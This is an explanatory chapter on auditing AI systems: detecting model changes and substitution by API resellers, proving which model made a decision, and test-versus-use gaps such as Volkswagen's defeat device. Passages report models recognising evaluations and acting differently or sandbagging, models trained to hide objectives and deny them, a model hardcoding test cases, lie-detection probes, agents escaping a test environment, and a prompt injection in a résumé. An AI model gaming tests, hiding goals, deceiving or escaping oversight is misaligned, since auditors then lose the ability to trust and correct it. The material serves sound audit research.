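Auditors can detect such changes by tracking the probabilities a model gives to possible first tokens of its output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens and compared each day's averages with the next day's. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights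 are public, where users might expect more stability. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes. Both declined to give details, but one said it makes changes regularly.

This method requires grey-box access, because the endpoint must return token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, did so. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a version that needs only black-box access in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that even at temperature 0, small rounding differences change which one the model returns. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. On open models that they had modified themselves, the method detected even a single step of extra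 training with an AUROC of 0.87.

They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, a public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. They again found that variety helped more than repetition, since five prompts with ten runs each worked better than one prompt with 50 runs.

An update in the middle of an audit can look like discrimination. If the auditor sends all the applications under name A on Monday and all those under name B on Tuesday, any change made overnight will look like an effect of the name. Sending the applications in random order prevents this. The auditor can also run a fixed set of cases at the start and end of the audit to check whether the system has changed.

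### Is it the model the provider names?

Some companies resell access to other companies' models, and a reseller can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether their answers matched the model they claimed to offer. On a set of medical questions, the official version of Gemini-2.5-flash got 84% right, while the resellers' versions got about 37%. The researchers caution that a match with another model is evidence that a reseller substituted that model, but doesn't prove it.

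To check a reseller, an auditor compares its outputs with those from a trusted source. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five questions that ask the model to choose from a short list, for example of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which items they tend to choose. The auditor asks the official service each question 1,000 times and the reseller each question 50 times, then compares the counts.

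Suppose the official model chooses red 300 times, blue 600 times and green 100 times, while the reseller's version chooses red 25 times, blue 20 times and green 5 times. For each count, the auditor calculates the number expected if both sources had the same preferences, and then

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} \approx 9.4,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.009. The auditor then combines the five questions' p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest:

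$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j)\big], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T.$$

If the other four questions show nothing, with p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.046, so one revealing question is just enough to flag the reseller at the 5% level.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, using each as the advertised model and each of the other 15 as its substitute. They ran 1,000 audits of each of these 240 combinations, and of each of the 16 cases in which the service was honest. For the four advertised models whose success rates they report in detail, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. But each of those rates covers 15 dishonest services and only one honest one, so even a test that wrongly flagged the honest service 7% of the time could score above 99.5%.

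The test also often flagged services that used the right model with different settings. When the researchers added instructions such as a required answer format, or lowered the temperature, some models failed the test nearly every time. A failed test therefore shows that the service behaves differently from the official one, but it doesn't show that the reseller swapped the model.

Substitution is harder to detect if the reseller uses the cheaper model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this for models whose weights are public, which the auditor can run locally. Their method works like this:

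1. Send 200 ordinary prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Use the local copy to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it.
3. Find the temperature that best centres these scores, to allow for honest differences in settings.
4. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
5. Flag the service if there are more of these than the advertised model itself would normally produce under a range of legitimate settings.

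On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. They also simulated a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time, and the median was 99%. The hardest substitute to detect was an earlier release of the advertised model. In one version of the test, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the earlier release answered a quarter of the requests and the auditor sent 400 prompts.

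Passing a test like this doesn't show how the service will behave next week. A reseller might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

### Tying the audit to the system in use

Suppose the lender's model passes an audit in March, and the lender declines an applicant in June. The applicant wants to know whether the audited model made that decision. Several methods can link the decision to the audited model, and they prove different things.

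| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | That the provider promised a particular version | Whether it kept the promise |
| Logs | What the lender recorded about each decision | Whether the records are true and complete |
| Cryptographic commitment | That a model shown later is the one fixed earlier | Whether that model made the decisions |
| Recomputation | That an output fits the stated model and settings, apart from rounding | Whether a model too similar to tell apart produced it |
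| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model produced a given output from a given input | Whether the input was true and the model fair |
| Secure hardware | Which software and model a chip loaded | Whether the chip is secure and handled the request |

Version pinning means asking for a model by a dated name that should always refer to the same version. It protects against announced updates, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that users have no practical way to verify that the version hasn't changed.

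Logs are more useful if they contain everything needed to rerun a decision, including the input, the model version, the settings and any random seed. Someone with access to the model can then repeat the calculation, although the outputs may not match exactly because of rounding. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier therefore recomputes the outputs under the stated conditions and tests whether they differ by more than harmless numerical noise would explain.

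A cryptographic commitment lets the lender fix its model in advance without revealing it. The lender runs the model file and a secret random number through a function that produces a short code, then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the lender can't feasibly find a different model that gives the same one. If a court later orders the lender to hand over the file and the random number, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches.

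*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) recommends combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to show that an organisation followed its rules consistently. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The lender could prove to the applicant that the committed model produced the decision from her application, while keeping the model secret. If the model uses random numbers, the lender should also commit to a seed that it can't choose freely. Otherwise it could keep trying seeds until one produced the decision it wanted.

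These proofs still take a lot of computation for large language models. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that a system called zkLLM took several minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion weights. Another system, TOPLOC, needs much less computation because it uses compact fingerprints of the calculation, but the provider still has to cooperate. A proof for the points table would take far less computation than one for a large language model.

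Secure hardware offers a faster alternative. A chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, which the auditor can compare with the audited version. To show that a particular decision came from the chip, the lender would need to have it sign the input and output together. Users have to trust the manufacturer, and trust that nobody has found a way round the chip's protections.

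Even proof that the audited model made a decision doesn't make the decision fair. Kim (2017) argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a response to Kroll and colleagues, that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. The lender could commit to its postcode model and prove that it had applied the model correctly to every decision, but the model's 8-point gap between groups would remain.

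## Does a system behave in use as it did under test?

Queries show how a system treats an auditor's cases, but a regulator usually wants to know how it treats real people. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that the results of black-box audits of AI are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They were comparing algorithms with hiring staff, who, if they know about an audit, can easily misreport whom they would hire.

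A system behaves in use as it did under test if the auditor tests the same fixed function that makes the real decisions and gives it the same information. The lender's points table meets these conditions because none of the facts it uses depends on whether the applicant exists. An invented application therefore gets the same points as an identical real one. The same goes for a logistic regression or an ordinary neural network that receives only the application form, as long as the lender uses it for real decisions and hasn't updated it since the audit.

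A system is not guaranteed to behave in use as it did under test. Cen and Alur list how to make sure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system's behaviour as an open problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite research showing that a company can manipulate an audit, and conclude that auditors should test whether their evidence is faithful.

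A passed test therefore supports a claim about use only with a further premise:

1. The system met the requirement when the auditor tested it.
2. The system treats the auditor's cases and real cases alike.
3. So the system meets the requirement in use.

More queries make the first line more certain but do nothing for the second. To see how the second can fail, let $f(x,s)$ be the system's output for case $x$, where $s$ is 1 during a test and 0 in use. The auditor measures the average of $f(x,1)$ over test cases but wants the average of $f(x,0)$ over real cases. The difference between them is

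$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[f(x,0)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f(x,1)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[f(x,0)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f(x,0)]}_{\text{different cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f(x,0)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f(x,1)]}_{\text{different treatment}}.$$

The "different treatment" part is always zero for the points table, but the "different cases" part can be large for any system, even if everyone involved is honest.

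### Test cases unlike real ones

Suppose the lender's neural network wrongly declines 1% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If 5% of the auditor's cases are self-employed, the auditor will find an error rate of $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$. If 40% of the lender's real applicants are self-employed, the error rate in use will be $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 8.6\%$. An auditor who knows the real mix can correct for the difference, but only for kinds of applicants that the test included.

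When a language model assesses a job application, the accompanying instructions and background text are also part of the input. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied how much this text matters in hiring. They adapted two earlier tests, one with short scenarios written by a language model and one with 111 real résumés from information technology. They varied the applicant's apparent race and gender, mainly through names, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings, and the researchers averaged the results over all four.

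In the simple version of the test, four open models showed racial gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, all four models became biased, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave these results:

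| Content of the prompt | Form of the answer | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| With Meta's details | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's details | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With Meta's details and an instruction to accept only the top 10% | Reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

(For the last row they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version, because it rejected nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a gap.)

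Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, which they had suspected was the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

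The "realistic" version still usually lacked a detailed job description and covered only one step of the hiring process, so 11 points isn't an estimate of the gap at any actual employer. But the experiment does show that a small gap under one prompt is weak evidence of a small gap under another.

This also affects how far one can rely on the 2026 audits. Among models from 2024 or later, Gao and colleagues found that ten of the 12 they tested for gender bias significantly favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, the same direction as in Karvonen and Marks. But they turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models and asked for one-word answers. In the earlier experiment, reasoning removed a gap of 6 to 9 points and a further instruction brought it back, so GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero gap might not hold for an employer who leaves reasoning on.

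An artificial test can also hide a gap by making the decisions too easy. Chen and Xiao, whose forced choices created an apparent gap, also asked models whether to shortlist each applicant. All the invented applicants met every mandatory requirement, and most of the models shortlisted everyone, which left no difference to measure. Some real applicants will be borderline, and a small difference in how a model scores them could decide the outcome.

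For these reasons, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) treats readiness for use in hiring as a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions. In one of its tests, a request embedded in a résumé had about a 96% risk of overriding the employer's rules. Clearly separating the rules from the résumé text in the prompt reduced that risk to below 6%. An auditor who tests only the underlying model can't know which of these figures applies to a particular employer.

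### Volkswagen's emissions software

Some systems behave differently under test than in use. Volkswagen, for example, sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

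The laboratory measurements were correct and repeatable. But every test had $s = 1$ in the equation, so no number of them could have revealed what happened at $s = 0$.

Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay \$4.3 Billion* recounts that West Virginia University published the results in March 2014. Emissions were much higher than in the laboratory, but the road tests didn't show why. Regulators ran their own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions, while its employees spent more than 18 months suggesting innocent technical explanations. The company agreed to plead guilty in January 2017.

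The innocent explanations were plausible because a steep hill or a cold morning could raise any diesel car's emissions. A gap between laboratory and road emissions therefore doesn't prove that a car responds to the test. This distinction was central to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), an English High Court ruling in claims by about 1.6 million people against several carmakers. Both sides agreed that the cars didn't have to meet the test's limits outside the test. The court held that a prohibited "defeat device" must sense the test and must be intended to make the emissions controls work better during it, so showing that the controls worked less well on the road wasn't enough.

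The court rejected most of the main allegations about the sample vehicles but ruled against some devices in Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. It found road tests difficult to interpret and none of the methods for isolating the effect of a particular engine setting entirely satisfactory. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers said they might appeal and called the court's reading of the law much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe.

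Regulators of algorithms face the same choice about what to prohibit. If the law prohibits only deliberately treating tests differently, the auditor has to separate the two parts of the equation and then prove the lender's intent, which queries can't do. If the law limits the error rate among real applicants, the auditor only has to measure that rate, and the reason for the gap matters only for fixing it.

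### Language models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but a language model can develop a similar ability, called evaluation awareness, without anyone programming it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

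Small differences between models may not mean much, because the results depend on the method. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the most effective ones for each, lowered the AUROC by as much as 0.08. When models judged real conversations, about 11% of the variation in their scores came from which model had written the replies. Li and colleagues adjusted for the first problem and partly for the second.

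A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. The share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. Anyone counting only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

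Developers now publish figures like these in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. This figure can't be compared directly with the institute's 45.5%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that developers use different metrics, some of which concern what a model represents internally and others what it says or does.

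A model could recognise every test and still answer exactly as it would in use, in which case the audit would be accurate. Li and colleagues measured only models' ability to recognise tests, not whether they behave differently as a result. There is some evidence that they do. *A Model Organism* describes an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly. It also reports that models often behave more safely when they mention that they may be in a test.

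That would make a model look safer under test than it is in use, but a model can also look less safe under test. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. It might also deliberately do badly in a test of ability. An auditor therefore can't correct for a model recognizing the test by subtracting a fixed safety margin from every result.

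None of this shows that recognition caused the gaps in the hiring experiments. The company details that Karvonen and Marks added may have changed the decision directly, or they may have made the prompt look less like a test, and an auditor can't tell which from the decisions alone.

### Evidence that test and use match

Historical records show how the system treated real people, so auditors who use them don't have to assume that it behaved in use as it did under test, at least for the period the records cover. This is an advantage of New York City's rule that audits of hiring tools should normally use historical data. But Cen and Alur describe several gaps in the rule. It forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex, so the analysis leaves out applicants who didn't state theirs. Employers may omit certain periods if they disclose this. The rule also doesn't specify whether the audit covers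 the tool alone or the whole hiring process, including the people who use the tool. A lender's records have a further gap, because nobody knows whether declined applicants would have repaid.

An auditor can also use records to check whether the system behaves the same way in use as under test. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 past applications at random, submits them again as test cases and compares the new decisions with the recorded ones. If all 3,000 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand past applications would get a different decision under test. This works only if the records are accurate, the model hasn't changed, and the same input always gives the same output. The check also can't establish with certainty how the system in use would treat invented cases, such as the altered half of a matched pair.

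In an unannounced test, the auditor uses the system as an ordinary customer would. Sweeney did this when she searched for names on Google, and Cen and Alur mention "sock puppet" audits, in which programs pose as users of an online platform. Regulators took a similar approach in the Volkswagen settlement, which required the company to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

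Auditors who don't announce themselves get no help from the company and usually have only black-box access. Submitting invented loan applications may also break the lender's terms of use or the law. If the auditor can submit only 30 a week, the 738 queries needed to estimate an approval rate to within 5 points would take almost six months, and the lender might update the model in the meantime. The applications are also still invented, so they may differ from real ones in ways that matter.

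Monitoring after release covers real cases and the current version of the system, so it can catch changes that the company never announced. However, it finds failures only after they have affected someone, and it can't supply matched pairs, because each applicant normally applies under one name. The rule of three also applies to monitoring. A lender with 100,000 applicants a year would need eleven days of decisions without a failure to show that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand, and about 30 years to show that it is below one in a million.

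Outsiders also depend on the company for records. According to Goyal and colleagues, only one outside investigation took place after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three researchers who conducted it spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

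## What does access to the internals add?

With white-box access, an auditor can follow a model's calculations, search for failures more efficiently than by guessing, and retrain a copy of the model to see what else it can do. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need such access, and gave five limits of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five points wrong, although she accepted the facts behind three of them.

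### Five criticisms and five replies

An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that these guesses often miss rare failures such as backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get, which show how a system treated real people. That is a good answer for a loan model with years of recorded decisions, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered won't be in the records, and an unreleased model has no records.

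Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. O'Neil agrees, but thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and leave finding the faulty part to whoever repairs the system. Whether the model itself refuses could still matter to an auditor if someone might steal it and run it without the filter.

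Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass a simple test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to pass it. O'Neil says auditors needn't care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, and she recommends a battery of tests rather than one. A larger battery is more likely to expose a biased rule, but it does little against a developer who can recognise every test, as Volkswagen did with its software.

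Auditors can try to explain a decision by changing the input and watching the output. According to Casper and colleagues, common methods of this kind often fail to identify the real cause, and language models' explanations of their own answers tend to be unfaithful. O'Neil agrees. She considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and would rather test for harm. Her claim is too broad for the lender's points table, where adding up the points fully explains the decision, but it is a reasonable concern about large neural networks.

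Finally, black-box audits give developers little help with repairs. A developer can train the model on the examples it got wrong, but this may leave the underlying problem in place. O'Neil accepts this limitation too. She thinks an auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to report only the problems that can be fixed.

On separate components and repairs, the two sides agree about the facts but disagree about what an audit is for. They also agree that black-box explanations are unreliable, but O'Neil doubts that anyone can explain these systems well, which is a question of fact. Another question of fact is whether the cases an auditor can collect are enough to predict how the system will treat the next one, and the answer depends on the system. O'Neil describes audits of systems that have already made decisions about many people, where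 the requirement usually concerns how they treat whole groups. Casper and colleagues also consider large general-purpose models, where one rare failure could do serious harm.

### Why queries come first

Cen and Alur hold that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model, because no other kind of access shows reliably how it behaves. Two developers can use the same training data, or even the same training procedure, and get models that differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor who has read all the lender's loan records would still not know the group gap of the network trained on them. Black-box tests also keep working if the lender switches to a different kind of model, as long as the form of the inputs and outputs stays the same.

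But Cen and Alur think queries are sometimes not enough, for example when an auditor needs to know whether developers made responsible choices. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that weight or drop it. They still think full access is often unnecessary.

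### What an auditor can do with the weights

Much of the advantage of white-box access in searching for failures comes from the gradient, which tells the auditor how a small change in each part of the input would change the model's score. Without the weights, an auditor who can see the score $s$ can estimate this by changing one input at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x)}{h},$$

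where $e_i$ means that only input $i$ changes. For an image classifier with 3 × 224 × 224 inputs, that takes 150,529 queries. With the weights, a single backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 values for a few times the work of one query. An auditor who sees only the final decision is worse off still, because most small changes won't alter it at all.

The auditor can then change the input in whichever direction makes a failure more likely, and repeat. This is harder with text, because words can't be changed by small amounts, but researchers have found workarounds. Outsiders can also find a successful attack on a model whose weights are public and try it on one whose weights are secret. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on models with public weights. An auditor can therefore get some of the benefit of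 white-box methods without white-box access to the target model.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure won't happen. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can reveal examples of pandering, but they can't rule it out. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can tell from the chatbot's internal activity if a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If it can't, the chatbot probably doesn't adapt its answers to that fact. (The classifier might also just be too weak to find the information.)

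An auditor with the weights can also train the model further. Researchers have almost completely undone the safety training of large language models by training them on a small number of harmful examples. By retraining a copy this way, an auditor can find out what the model could do for someone who stole it, which its ordinary refusals don't show.

### How much access, data and computing power?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each kind of resource helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied what each probe had to work with:

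- **Access** began with the target model's output and then added the scores or probabilities behind it. After that came the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate results between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries, or of recorded conversations in the case of language models.
- **Computing power** was the number of weights in the probe.

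They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

In one task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with group gaps of many sizes, and the probe had to estimate each classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest probes, and larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The small effect of access makes sense because a group gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see. Computing power helps only auditors who train a probe, since subtracting one approval rate from another requires almost none.

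Access mattered much more for detecting false answers. In this task, a dishonest developer receives one query but reports the model's response to another. The researchers chose substitute queries that reversed the model's decision but kept its apparent confidence about the same. They used 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to label each response as genuine or false.

When the probe was given only the decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, or chance level, regardless of its size or the number of queries. An "approve" alone could have come from either application. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains more information about which application the model processed. Beyond about 100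 queries per model, more data made little difference.

Even with all the layers, the average rises to only about 0.69. The experiment also assumes that the developer hands over the real internal activity from the substituted query. A developer who lies about the decision might lie about that too, although Goyal and colleagues point out that many layers of activity are harder to fake than one answer. A black-box auditor may also have evidence that the probe lacked, because a lender's false answers may not match its recorded decisions on the same applications.

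### Detecting lies

In the third task, the probe had to tell whether a language model was lying. The researchers used recorded conversations with four open models of 24 to 72 billion weights. Hidden instructions told the models either to be truthful or to deceive, and users then asked them whether statements were true. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got that statement right when not told to deceive. The probe saw the question and the answer but not the instructions.

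| Access | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts with one hidden layer worked slightly better than 3,000 without any. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

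The value of access also varied between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A regulator who set access rules after studying only Gemma would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral needs.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as when a model denies knowing something because the user has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. When models lied under similar pressure by choosing a different answer from the one they normally gave, the probes did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). When the probes could see hidden layers, extra training data usually made them slightly worse at detecting new lies.

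Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to detect signs of the instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who advertises a lie detector's score of 0.99 should therefore say which lies it was tested on. The researchers recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another.

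### Looking for an unknown problem

In all three tasks, the probe was trained on labelled examples of what it had to detect, but auditors often don't know what might be wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. They then asked four teams to find out what the model had been trained to do.

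*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues note that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send queries failed. But only one team worked under that restriction, and the comparison doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which is outside-the-box access.

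Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They gave each of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

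| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing how the target's answer begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the target's internal activity towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the three most successful methods. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat. All three are black-box methods, but an auditor would need more than an ordinary chat window to use them.

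One target model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent discovered this by having the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it.

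White-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. On these, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

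A tool could find useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A white-box tool detected internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An investigator with better judgment might have followed that clue, so the results partly measure Claude Haiku 4.5's skill as an auditor.

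### When a model explains itself

An auditor may have little need to look inside a model that truthfully describes its own rule. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small language models. Each had learned a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input contained ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation and others to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

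| What the auditor had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best white-box tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The percentages are the share of correct predictions, with margins of error of about 2 points. The best white-box tool used gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. It helped when the model's explanations were missing or false, but when they were true, asking the model worked at least as well. Tools that didn't measure each fact's effect on the decision gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that several of these tools mostly detected which facts were in the input, whether or not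 the rule used those facts.

The last row comes from a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions. When the explanations were false, it did about as well as the best white-box tool, without access to the model's internals. Knowing what kind of rule to look for can therefore replace some access, as it did for the auditor searching for an income cut-off. More queries can also replace some access. With only three decisions, the white-box tool added about 10 points when explanations were missing or false, but its lead shrank as the number of decisions grew.

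### Do these results apply to real problems?

Researchers had planted all of these hidden behaviours, and problems that arise in ordinary training may be different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return. When the code's two parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

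The researchers asked an AI agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. They tested three tools that read internal activity, each of which had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. None improved the agent's predictions. The tools' output usually contained references to both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and run the model instead. They didn't allow tools that alter a model's internal activity, so their result doesn't apply to those.

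The way researchers plant a behaviour can also affect which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the models from *Pando* had lost some of their general ability to hold a conversation. They trained new versions with the same hidden rules but less damage. The logit lens, a white-box tool, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some white-box tools may therefore have done badly partly because the test models were damaged. In a separate set of models, trained to have clinical biases, an AI auditor's success at finding the biases was also related to how well the models had kept their original abilities and manner of answering.

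More internal evidence can also make an audit look better than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), reports cited an average of 3.87 pieces of evidence when based on black-box evidence and 10.13 when based on white-box evidence. But when the researchers shuffled the white-box evidence so that it no longer matched the case, the reports still cited 9.65 pieces, so a reader could hardly have told from the count that the evidence was mismatched.

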